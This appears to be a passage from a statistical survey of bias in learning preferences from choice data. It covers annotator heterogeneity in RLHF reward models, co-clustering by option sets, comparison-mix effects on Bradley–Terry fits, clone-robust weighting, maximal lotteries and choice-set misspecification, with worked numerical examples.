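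Other work on chatbot feedback lets the weights vary between annotators, as the conditional multinomial logit does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the estimated reward. One common model gives each annotator a rationality parameter, which multiplies all of that person's weights by the same number. It can describe a careless annotator but not one who likes jargon. Another model uses a table of coefficients like $B$ but requires it to be low rank, meaning that it combines a few shared patterns. With 1,000 answer features and 50 facts about each annotator, a full table has 50,000 entries, while one built from three patterns needs at most 3,150 numbers.

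### Having different people judge the same answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend randomised or targeted data collection instead of relying on whatever users ask. However, *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users often know more about their topic than hired annotators do, which is one reason developers let them write the prompts. Assigning a nurse answers about tax law would improve the overlap, but she might judge them poorly.

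Answers are easy to randomise. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes having two chatbots respond to a user's prompt, then showing the user one response at random to rate. Each response then has a known probability of being shown, whoever the user is. This allows a fair comparison of the chatbots on the prompts that people send, but it doesn't randomise who writes which prompt, so responses to experts' prompts are still rated only by experts.

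Zhang, Milli and colleagues also randomised the prompts in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60. Every prompt came with four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to represent different values. The option sets therefore did not depend on who was choosing, except that they were translated into local languages.

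The Community Alignment training dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. In the helpful and harmless data, and in an earlier dataset called PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least 10 people judged, so analysts can compare how different people respond to the same option set. But only the opening prompts were fixed, and only in some conversations. Annotators wrote all later prompts themselves.

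Shared prompts help little if the answers are all alike. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers independently from each of 21 chatbots, and on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values. When they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. In a test with simulated judgments, models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers barely moved towards the values the judge favoured. Models fine-tuned on the diverse answers beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

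A researcher can also assign annotators an objective. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a small study in which six annotators judged answers to coding prompts on behalf of a person described to them. Each annotator saw both descriptions, both pairs of chatbots and both types of prompt. A balanced design like this can supply the mismatched cases that the helpful and harmless data lacked, but it measures how well annotators imagine someone else's preferences.

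Annotators' reasons can also help when features or objectives vary together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used explanations such as "avoids collisions" to identify which aspect of a robot's behaviour a preference was about. Its reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the test conditions changed. This approach requires people to know and report their real reasons.

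The most detailed covariate is the chooser's identity. It satisfies preference ignorability automatically, as long as people's tastes don't change, but it leaves very little data for each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) tested how much it adds. They fine-tuned one model on everyone's PRISM judgments pooled together and another that also learned a set of numbers for each user. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both models, a generic model, and one that received a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individual model's advantage over the pooled one was marginal.

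This could mean that people's tastes in chatbot answers differ less than expected, or that the typical PRISM participant's 19 comparisons were too few to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that prompts partly sort users by preference, so a model trained on pooled data can learn what people who send a certain kind of prompt tend to like. The returning participants wrote their own prompts again, so the pooled model could still use the prompts to predict their preferences. If they had judged answers to one another's prompts, those predictions would have been less accurate, and the individual model might have had a larger advantage.

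## Grouping choosers and situations by the options offered

IPW and regression both need facts about the chooser, and many datasets have none. A streaming service's log might contain only an anonymous viewer number, the films on the viewer's screen and the film they picked. But if the service showed one viewer mostly romances and another mostly dramas, those lists are a clue to what each viewer likes. Tomlinson and colleagues use the clue in place of covariates, so the dependence that caused the bias becomes a source of information. Their method has four steps:

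1. Make a table $R$ with a row for each chooser and a column for each item. The entry $R_{ai}$ is 1 if item $i$ was in chooser $a$'s option set, and 0 otherwise.
2. Sort the rows and columns into groups at the same time with spectral co-clustering, a technique developed to group documents together with the words in them.
3. Fit a separate logit model to the choices of each group of choosers.
4. To predict what someone in the data would pick from a different option set, use the logit for their group.

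### Romance fans and drama fans

Suppose a service has two romances and two dramas, and four viewers see these lists:

| | Romance 1 | Romance 2 | Drama 1 | Drama 2 | Viewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.46 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Film's score | 1.00 | 0.46 | −0.46 | −1.00 | |

Co-clustering computes the scores from the zeros and ones, without using the films' genres. It finds scores for which the average score of the films shown to each viewer is $\sigma$ times that viewer's score, and the average score of the viewers shown each film is $\sigma$ times that film's score. Giving all viewers and films the same score satisfies this with $\sigma = 1$, but doesn't divide them into groups. The solution with the next largest value, $\sigma = 0.73$, gives the scores in the table. For example,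 the films shown to Ben have an average score of $(1 + 0.46 - 0.46)/3 = 0.33$, which is 0.73 times his score. Ann and Ben have positive scores and form one group with the two romances, while Carla and Dev form another with the dramas. To find more than two groups, the algorithm computes several sets of scores and groups people whose scores are similar.

Now let each row stand for 100 viewers. Viewers like Ann and Ben pick any given romance three times as often as any given drama, viewers like Carla and Dev do the reverse, and nobody distinguishes between two films of the same genre. A single logit fitted to all 400 choices gives Romance 1 odds of 1.22 to 1 over Romance 2, because Romance 2 also appeared on some drama fans' lists, where it usually lost. The same model gives Romance 2 and Drama 1 equal weights, which is wrong for every viewer. Separate logits for the two groups recover the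 odds of 3 to 1 in each, but the romance group's logit has no value for Drama 2 because nobody in that group was offered it.

In the pet shop, the option sets divide the visitors into the 1,000 who saw a fish and the 600 who did not. Separate logits give dog shares of 70% and 50%. The average weighted by group size is 62.5%, which is correct for the population even though 100 of the visitors who saw the fish are cat people. But it is correct only because the fish has no effect. If the fish did make dogs more attractive, the 1,000 visitors' choices could look the same, and the analyst would wrongly expect their dog share to stay at 70% after the shop removed the fish. Everyone in a group saw the same animals, so the choices within it cannot show whether the fish has an effect.

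### How much separation the method needs

In Theorem 8 of Tomlinson and colleagues' paper, each chooser and each item has a type. An item appears in a chooser's option set with probability $p$ if their types match and with a lower probability $q$ if they do not. According to the theorem, co-clustering recovers the types with high probability if the groups are large and the gap between $p$ and $q$ is wide.

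A simplified calculation shows how the two requirements trade off. Suppose the analyst already knows which films are romances and which are dramas, with $s$ of each, and assigns each of $m$ viewers to the genre they saw more of. If the service includes each film independently, a viewer sees on average $s(p-q)$ more films of their own genre than of the other, and the variance of this difference is $s[p(1-p) + q(1-q)]$. Using a bell-curve approximation, the analyst can expect to place nearly everyone correctly when

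$$s\,(p-q)^2 > 2\,\big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] \ln m.$$

With 10,000 viewers and inclusion rates of 60% and 20%, about 46 films of each genre are enough, while rates of 30% and 20% require about 680. The real task is harder because the algorithm must also work out the genres, which requires enough viewers of each type.

### Online shoppers

Tomlinson and colleagues tried the method on YOOCHOOSE, a public dataset of browsing and buying at an online shop. They used 29 product categories as the items and sorted the choosers into 2 to 10 clusters based on their option sets. Logits fitted to these clusters matched the choices better than mixed logits or logits fitted to random clusters.

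The paper describes the likelihoods in its simulation as held out, meaning computed on choices not used for fitting, but doesn't say whether those for YOOCHOOSE were. A model with more parameters nearly always fits its own training data better, and ten logits for 29 categories have 252 more free parameters than one. Splitting people at random should therefore improve the training log-likelihood by about 126. The random clusters measure this gain, so an advantage over them is unlikely to come from overfitting alone.

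The comparison with the mixed logit is less convincing. The researchers fitted it with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each chooser's probable group and refitting each group's logit. EM can settle on a suboptimal solution, and they stopped it after an hour. The mixed logit also assumes the same mix of people for every option set, and confounding violates that assumption.

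A better fit also doesn't show that the clusters are groups of people with different tastes. By the rough rule above, with two groups of about 14 categories each, the analyst could place 10,000 shoppers correctly only if a typical shopper's option set contained around three-quarters of the categories in one group and a tenth of those in the other. Also, if each person has only one option set, fitting a separate logit to each cluster amounts to letting preference weights depend on the option set, so a real context effect would improve the fit just as different tastes would.

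### What the clusters stand for

A streaming service may have different licences in Canada and France, and a chain store may stock different brands in different branches. Co-clustering by the options offered would then produce groups that correspond to countries or branches. On a site with a recommender, the groups may instead reflect what the recommender predicted about people, including incorrect predictions.

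Such clusters can still remove the bias. If the service builds its lists only from a guess at each viewer's favourite genre, the lists are unrelated to taste among viewers with the same guess, just as when the pet shop relied on visitors' last pets. The estimates are then right for each group as a whole, but calling one group "romance fans" would mislabel every viewer in it whom the service had misjudged.

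Bias remains when option sets depend on taste within a cluster. This happens if the recommender uses a more detailed profile than a few clusters can represent, or if people build their own option sets by browsing, as in an online shop.

A related method replaces clusters with a continuous measure. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, treat watching a film as a treatment and the rating as its outcome. They first model which films each user watched and compute $\hat a_{ui}$, how likely user $u$ was to watch film $i$ given their other viewing. Then they add this number to the model of ratings:

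$$\text{rating}_{ui} = \theta_u \cdot \beta_i + \gamma_u \hat a_{ui} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\theta_u$ holds the user's preferences, $\beta_i$ the film's attributes, and $\gamma_u$ how the user's ratings vary with $\hat a_{ui}$. In their example, a woman who mostly watches westerns has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. A standard recommender gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. Their model gives them more weight because she was likely to come across only a few and liked both that she watched.

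Wang and colleagues report better predictions than standard methods, including on shopping data where people had rated randomly selected items. YOOCHOOSE does not allow this check. But the approach detects only hidden factors that affect several items at once. In the pet shop, only the fish's availability varies, so there is no pattern across items to learn from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistician Alexander D'Amour constructed cases in which methods of this kind cannot identify the causal effect, though they argue that those cases rest on different assumptions.

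### Grouping people by their choices

The more common approach is to group people who choose alike. A mixed logit with a few types of chooser does this in one step. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) first clusters people by their observed rewards, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster, and reports that this compares favourably with EM. The method replaces missing rewards with zeros before clustering, so two people with the same tastes can look different if they tried different items. The clusters may therefore partly reflect what people were offered.

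Amirnequiee, Naoum-Sawaya and Pun (2025), in *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation*, divide customers into segments and learn each segment's preferences at the same time. Their model allows for customers who misjudge a product's features. It handles inconsistent choices by giving more weight to past choices that are more relevant for predicting future ones. They report predictions that are more accurate and vary less.

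All these methods need a number of groups. One principled choice is the smallest number of rankings that explains every observed pick, but a few mistakes can inflate it. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, therefore charges for both rankings and mistakes. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the smallest number of picks that $k$ rankings leave unexplained, the estimate is the $k$ that minimises

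$$k + \lambda\, \varepsilon_k.$$

An extra ranking is worth including only if it explains at least $1/\lambda$ more picks. Liang applies this to a study of 500 Danish households buying milk. No single ranking could explain more than two-thirds of the households. Five rankings explained them all, but the fifth accounted for only eight. If a ranking has to explain at least ten households, the fifth is excluded and those eight households' choices count as mistakes.

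Liang proves that, with enough data and a suitable $\lambda$, the method finds the right number of rankings if the rankings are few and lead to sufficiently different choices, and if mistakes are rare. The right $\lambda$ depends on how often people make mistakes, which the analyst may not know. Unlike a standard mixed logit, Liang's model allows the option set to depend on which ranking is in use.

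Even when people choose without error, their choices may not reveal how many rankings they hold. Suppose some people rank three options 1, 2, 3, others 1, 3, 2, and others 3, 2, 1. The middle group picks 1 whenever it is available, as the first group does, and picks 3 over 2, as the last group does. If the analyst doesn't know who made which choice, the first and last groups' rankings are enough to explain every choice. Linking several choices to the same person would reveal the middle group, because only its members pick both 1 over 3 and 3 over 2.

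Models of customer preferences don't need sharp groups. In *Revealed Preference at Scale*, Kallus and Udell (2015) give each type of customer its own value for every item and require the resulting table to be approximately low rank, like the coefficient tables in some annotator models. Three clusters are a special case, because a table in which every row is one of three lists has rank at most three. Low rank also allows customers who fall between clusters, such as someone who is partly a romance fan and partly a drama fan.

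In Kallus and Udell's simulations, customers picked from random sets of 10 items. The low-rank method was more accurate than a separate logit for each type of customer in almost every case. Separate logits came close only with the fewest parameters (100 types and 100 items), the highest rank (25) and the most data (a million choices). Kallus and Udell also prove an upper bound on the error, but its constant is over 2,000, so the bound is uninformative for datasets of realistic size. The proof assumes that the option sets are random, a limitation they acknowledge, so the bound does not apply if a shop shows people what they already like.

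Clustering also appears in inverse optimization. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, study people who balance several objectives, such as an investor who wants high returns and low risk. Different observed decisions can come from different weights on the objectives. Dong and Zeng assign each observed decision $z_n$ to the nearest of $K$ ideal decisions $x_k$, minimising

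$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_k \lVert z_n - x_k \rVert^2.$$

This is the objective of K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Here, each centre $x_k$ must also be the best decision for some set of weights. *Expert Learning through Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2020) uses this connection to develop two faster algorithms. But the distance between two decisions is a good guide to the difference in weights only if both people had the same options. A cautious investor and a bold one may hold the same portfolio if the bold one's pension plan offers only safe funds.

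### Groups of annotators

Reward learning researchers have also begun to group people by their choices. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used a public dataset in which hired workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a small language model to predict the preferred summary while learning a short list of numbers for each worker. They then split 21 workers into two groups, placing workers with similar lists together, and trained a reward model for each group.

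The pooled model predicted 52.1% of preferences correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%, all barely better than guessing. The evidence that the groups exist is also weak. Each worker was represented by eight numbers, and cosine similarity between workers ranged from −0.88 to 0.80. Twenty-one workers make 210 pairs, and if their numbers were random, one would expect about two pairs to have a similarity above 0.80 or below −0.80.

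Assigning each person to a single group loses information when people differ by degrees. *PEBS* (2026) instead adjusts for how each person uses a 0–100 rating scale. It applies empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which estimates each rater's habits and pulls the estimate towards the average, most strongly for raters with little data. In a simple version, the estimate for a rater with $n$ ratings puts a weight of $n/(n+\kappa)$ on their own data and the rest on the average, where $\kappa$ is larger when ratings are noisier or raters are more alike. If $\kappa$ is 20, a rater's own data gets 20% of the weight with 5 ratings and 80% with 80 ratings.

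Shrinkage also predicts the average for a new rater, whereas co-clustering makes no prediction because a new person has no row in the table. An analyst could add a row once the site had shown that person something, but this would help only if the site still chose its lists in the same way. If it had switched to random lists, the new row would contain no information about taste. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies another solution, a single model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons, without retraining.

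These methods for annotators all start from people's judgements. Kirk and colleagues suggested that prompts partly sort users by preference. If so, an analyst could also group users by what they ask about and fit a reward model to each group, although a group that asks medical questions might still contain both doctors and patients.

### Grouping situations

The same person may also choose differently in different situations. An analyst can group option sets instead of people and fit separate weights for each group. For example, hotel searches with cheap results could go in one group and those with expensive results in another. Grouping by option set doesn't require knowing who made the choices.

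A smoother version lets the weights change gradually with $\bar y_C$, the average features of the option set:

$$v_i = (\theta + A\,\bar y_C) \cdot y_i.$$

This is a context-effect model, but Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the option set can stand in for the chooser's covariates. Suppose the true weights depend on the chooser, as $\theta + B x_a$, and the site sets the average features of each list by the rule $\bar y_C = W x_a + z$. If $W$ is invertible, then $x_a = W^{-1}(\bar y_C - z)$, so the analyst can replace the missing covariates with the average features and get the same predictions. The substitution fails when the site changes its rule, because the same list then goes to different people.

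Grouping does not add information that the option sets lack. If the searches that returned only four-star hotels form their own group, the analyst still cannot estimate that group's weight on stars. But the analyst can now see that this weight is unknown, which the pooled estimate of zero hid.

Estimates from small groups are also noisy. Kallus and Udell's low-rank model can help because its rows can be store branches or time periods as well as customers. It can then use patterns from other branches to improve the estimates for a branch with few sales, but the option sets must still be random.

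If the weights differ between two groups of situations, the analyst needs a test of whether the difference is more than chance, and a separate argument about its cause. Seeing a list of expensive hotels may make people care less about price, or people who already care less about price may be shown more expensive lists. Observing the same people in both situations separates these explanations. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues that did this for six kinds of financial decision. A single attitude to risk could explain all six decisions for just over 30% of the people. Because each person faced all six, differences between people cannot explain why the others' decisions did not fit a single attitude.

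## Reweighting when some options or comparisons are over-represented

The corrections so far deal with differences between choosers. But the mix of comparisons in the data can also change the estimated weights, even when everyone has the same tastes or the same mix of people judges every comparison. This happens when a logit model does not fit people's choices exactly, because the maximum likelihood estimate is then a compromise between pairs, and the most frequent pairs influence it most. If the model does fit exactly, extra comparisons of one pair only make the estimates more precise.

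### What the fit converges to

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derived this compromise for the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log odds that people choose $i$ over $j$, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. Scores $r$ fit exactly if $r_i - r_j = \ell_{ij}$ for every pair. If no scores do this and the log odds are small, then with enough data the fitted scores are close to the ones that minimise

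$$\sum_{\text{pairs } ij} \rho_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2.$$

The squares arise because the logit curve is almost straight near 50%. Maximum likelihood makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. When the log odds $\ell$ are near zero, the chance of winning is approximately $1/2 + \ell/4$, and substituting this into the condition gives the equations for weighted least squares.

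Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People notice some differences more easily than others, so the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, all in some small unit. Most people make the right choice in every pair. But for scores to fit exactly, the log odds of A over C would have to be 1 + 5 = 6. If we fix C's score at 0 and sample the three pairs equally, the least-squares equations are

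$$2A - B = 2, \qquad 2B - A = 4,$$

which give $A = 8/3$ and $B = 10/3$. B ranks first, although most people prefer A to B, because B beats C by so much.

Now suppose the data contain $w$ comparisons of B with C for every comparison in each of the other pairs. The solution becomes

$$A = \frac{1 + 7w}{1 + 2w}, \qquad B = \frac{10w}{1 + 2w},$$

so A ranks first when $w$ is less than 1/3. People would still make the same choices in every pair. The only change is how often someone asked them about B and C.

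The threshold of 1/3 applies when the log odds are small. With a unit of 0.4, people choose A over each of the others 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. B still ranks first under equal sampling, but A now ranks first when $w$ falls below 0.54. Xing found the same kind of misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

A model with too few features also fits some comparisons at the expense of others. Suppose everyone values a 100-word answer at 0, a 200-word answer at 3 and a 300-word answer at 2, in the same small units. An analyst who assumes a constant weight per 100 words cannot reproduce these values. If each pair is compared equally often, the least-squares weight is 1, and the model ranks the longest answer highest. If the comparison of 200 with 300 words appears more than seven times as often as each of the others, the weight turns negative,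 and the model ranks the shortest answer highest, although people like it least. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem showing that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

### Average win rates and near-duplicates

When a model can give each answer its own score, the fitted ranking has a simple interpretation. Suppose both answers in every comparison are random draws from one pool, $D$. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the pool:

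$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathrm{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\Pr(y \succ y')\big].$$

This is a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The proof again uses the fact that the fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But an answer's average win rate depends on which other answers are in the pool.

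Chatbots often express one idea in many slightly different ways, so a pool of their answers can contain many near-duplicates. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show how this can change the winner. In their example, 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Each person follows a logit model and prefers each answer to the next one down at odds of 10 to 1. The table gives each answer's win rates, counting a comparison with itself as 50%:

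| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Before the copy, a ranks first. Afterwards half the pool is c, which b usually beats, so b ranks first.

An analyst can merge exact copies before fitting. Near-copies, such as two answers that differ by one synonym, are harder because there is no natural point at which to stop merging. Procaccia and colleagues therefore count similar answers less. They represent each answer as a point in a space $S$ of possible answers, usually by means of an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the data. The weighted fit maximises

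$$\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,\Pr(y \succ y')\,\log \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where the last term keeps the scores from becoming too large.

Suppose $S$ is a square with sides of length 1 and there are answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its near-copy together have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the third answer had alone.

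Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes no existing score by more than $\delta$ and gives the new answer a score within $\delta$ of its neighbour's. They prove that the weighted fit is robust in this sense and the standard fit is not. The proof assumes that the win rates in the data are accurate and that each annotator's reward changes gradually across $S$. Like the standard fit, the weighted fit ranks answers by average win rate, but it counts each opponent in proportion to its weight.

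They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three types of annotator with the same pattern of preferences as in the table. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-duplicates of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The standard reward model gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art on the second, while the weighted model's averages hardly changed.

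The experiment shows that near-duplicates can change the result with real text, but Procaccia and colleagues built the datasets to contain the problem and say the experiment does not show how common it is. The choice of $S$ is also questionable. In the main test, $S$ was a unit cube in about 1,500 dimensions. A typical point in that cube is about 22 units from zero, while the embeddings have length 1, so almost no point in it resembles the embedding of a description of Paris. When they repeated the test with an $S$ closer to the observed answers, romance still came first in both datasets.

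A similar correction had appeared earlier in robotics. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, studied robots that infer what people want from the paths they choose. The red and blue bus problem arises here too, because a logit model predicts that fewer people will go left of an obstacle when there are several near-identical paths on the right. Their model divides each path's share by its total similarity to all the paths available:

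$$\Pr(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}.$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward of path $\xi$, and $s$ measures how similar two paths are. In an online study, 47.5% of participants went left when there was one good path on each side. In a separate group with three good paths on the right, 41% went left. The logit model predicted 23% and the new model predicted 47.5%. That group had only 37 people, which is enough to rule out the logit prediction but too few to detect a modest error in the new model's prediction.

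Bobu and colleagues changed the model of how a person chooses from a large option set, while Procaccia and colleagues kept the logit model for each annotator and changed how much each comparison counts in the fit. Both corrections need a measure of similarity, and more options count as duplicates when that measure is broader.

### A third colour

Adding an option can change the ranking even if it doesn't duplicate an existing one. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, simulated a population in which two-fifths of people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three-fifths rank blue first, red second and green last. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using a reward model fitted to 2,048 simulated comparisons. The trained model almost always answered blue when the comparisons involved only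 red and blue, but almost always answered red when green was included.

The average win rates explain the reversal. Red beats blue 40% of the time and green every time, for an average of 70%, while blue beats each of the others 60% of the time. The ranking depends on how often green appears, and blue would rank first if green appeared less than half as often as each of the other colours. This is not a context effect, because nobody's preference between red and blue depends on green.

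Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory that selects options at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Let $M(y, y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ for which

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \ge 0$$

for every other set of probabilities $q$. In other words, no other way of picking an option would win a majority against it on average. If one option beats every other by majority vote, it gets a probability of 1.

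The lottery uses each pair's majority, so how often each pair appears does not matter as long as there is enough data to measure every majority. In Xing's example, it picks A however the pairs are sampled. In the colour simulation, a language model trained to approximate the lottery answered blue whether or not green was included. When the population's majorities formed a cycle, this model gave each colour about a third of the time. The model trained on a single reward always answered green, although the preferences did not favour it.

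For the answers a, b and c above, the lottery's probabilities are 42%, 15% and 42%. An exact copy of c would share c's 42% and leave the other probabilities unchanged. However, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a near-copy can change the lottery however closely it resembles the original. If a near-copy of c won 50.1% of its comparisons with c and otherwise did equally well, it would take the whole 42% and c would get nothing. This does no harm if the two answers are interchangeable.

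Blue may not be the better answer in the colour simulation, since two-fifths of the population rank it last and nobody ranks red last. The average win rate tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, while a maximal lottery follows the majority in each pair. Halpern and colleagues report one argument for the lottery, which assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1. The model multiplies reward differences by a factor $\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ means less noise. When $\eta$ is large, the highest possible average reward is, in the worst case, about $\eta/2$ times what the lottery achieves. No method that uses only one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a better ratio. For the option with the highest average win rate, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$. The ordinary fit may still do better for a particular population,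 because these ratios describe worst cases.

The lottery also does not estimate preference weights. It gives the probability of each option but not how much people would pay for another star or a shorter trip. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to chatbots in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They argue that a reward model implicitly compares each answer with the pool of answers it was trained on, while a model that sees both answers is essentially unaffected by the pool. This is true with unlimited data, but with limited data such a model may still make more mistakes on kinds of pairs that were rare in training.

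### Which distribution to aim for

An analyst who wants a single set of preference weights has to decide how much each comparison should count. Leaving the data unweighted means accepting whatever mix of comparisons they happen to contain. Inverse probability weighting, as Tomlinson and colleagues defined it, reweights the data to approximate a dataset in which every option set is equally likely. This target is as good as any other if the choice model is right, but if the model is wrong, a different target can give different preference weights.

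Testing the predictions does not settle which target is right. The next table compares two fits to Xing's three answers, one with equal sampling and one with the pair BC a fifth as common as the others. The errors are average squared errors in the predicted log odds, on test data with each mix of pairs:

| Fit | A | B | Error when all pairs are equally common | Error when BC is a fifth as common |
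|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| BC a fifth as common | 1.71 | 1.43 | 4.59 | 1.62 |

Each fit performs best on test data that resemble its own training data. More data would make the estimates of the three log odds more precise, but would not show which test matters.

Sometimes the intended use determines how to weight the data. A hotel site that wants to forecast bookings can weight its data to match the lists it plans to show. For a chatbot, a natural target is the pool of answers it might give, but training changes that pool. In the standard method, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. With a unit of 0.4 and equal sampling, B's score in Xing's example is only 0.12 higher than A's, but if $\beta$ is 20, training multiplies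 the odds of B over A by about 12. Comparisons drawn from the new chatbot would include B far more often, and a reward model fitted to them would have a different target from the first one.

Procaccia and colleagues aim instead for even coverage of the space of possible answers. Their robustness theorem holds for a given embedding and $S$, and Halpern and colleagues note that the analyst still has to specify when two answers count as close. Choices can help with part of this; for example, if annotators treat food and restaurant descriptions alike in every comparison, that is evidence that the two are duplicates as far as preferences go.

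But the choices don't determine how much each topic should count. Two analysts could agree on every win rate and still weight the topics differently. One might treat food, art and romance as three topics and give each a third of the weight, which would rank romance first. The other might divide the descriptions into food and culture, give each half the weight, and split culture's half equally between art and romance. These are the same proportions that the extra restaurant descriptions produced, and they rank art first.

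They can at least check whether their disagreement matters by refitting the model under each target and comparing the rankings. In this example, if art and romance get equal weight, romance ranks first as long as food gets less than about 42% of the total weight.

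## When the observer does not know the option set

Every correction so far needs a record of what each person could choose. Often that record is missing, or it lists options that the person never noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also stocks a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but its wrapper is dull and she doesn't see it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

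The robot in their analysis starts with a probability for each possible list of weights $\theta$. After the person makes a choice $c$, it updates these probabilities by the rule

$$\Pr(\theta \mid c, C_R) \;\propto\; \Pr(\theta)\,\frac{e^{r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C_R} e^{r_\theta(c')}}.$$

Here $r_\theta(c)$ is the value of the choice under the weights $\theta$, and $C_R$ is the option set that the robot assumes. The fraction is the logit formula. Its denominator is wrong because the person chose from a different set, $C_H$.

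If the person picks something outside $C_R$, the robot's mistake about the option set is obvious, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour. The person's choice does not reveal other mistakes about the set.

### Five kinds of mistake

Freedman and colleagues sort the remaining mistakes by whether the assumed set is contained in the person's real set, contains it, or partly overlaps it, and by whether the real set includes the best option found in either set. If the assumed set is contained in the real one, the real set must include the best option, so only five of the six combinations are possible.

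They simulated each class 24 times, in four 20-by-20 grids. The simulated person wanted to reach a goal square quickly and avoid lava, and showed the robot the best path in the real set. The robot used this path to estimate the weights on lava and time, then planned its own path. Regret is the reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the mistake helped.

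| Assumed set | Could the person pick the best option? | Mean regret | Robot's typical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Larger | No | 0.23 | Too low |
| Overlapping | No | 2.06 | Varied |

The last class is the worst because it is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one example, the person had to choose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The assumed set contained that path and several better ones, but not the worse path the person had rejected. The robot concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth.

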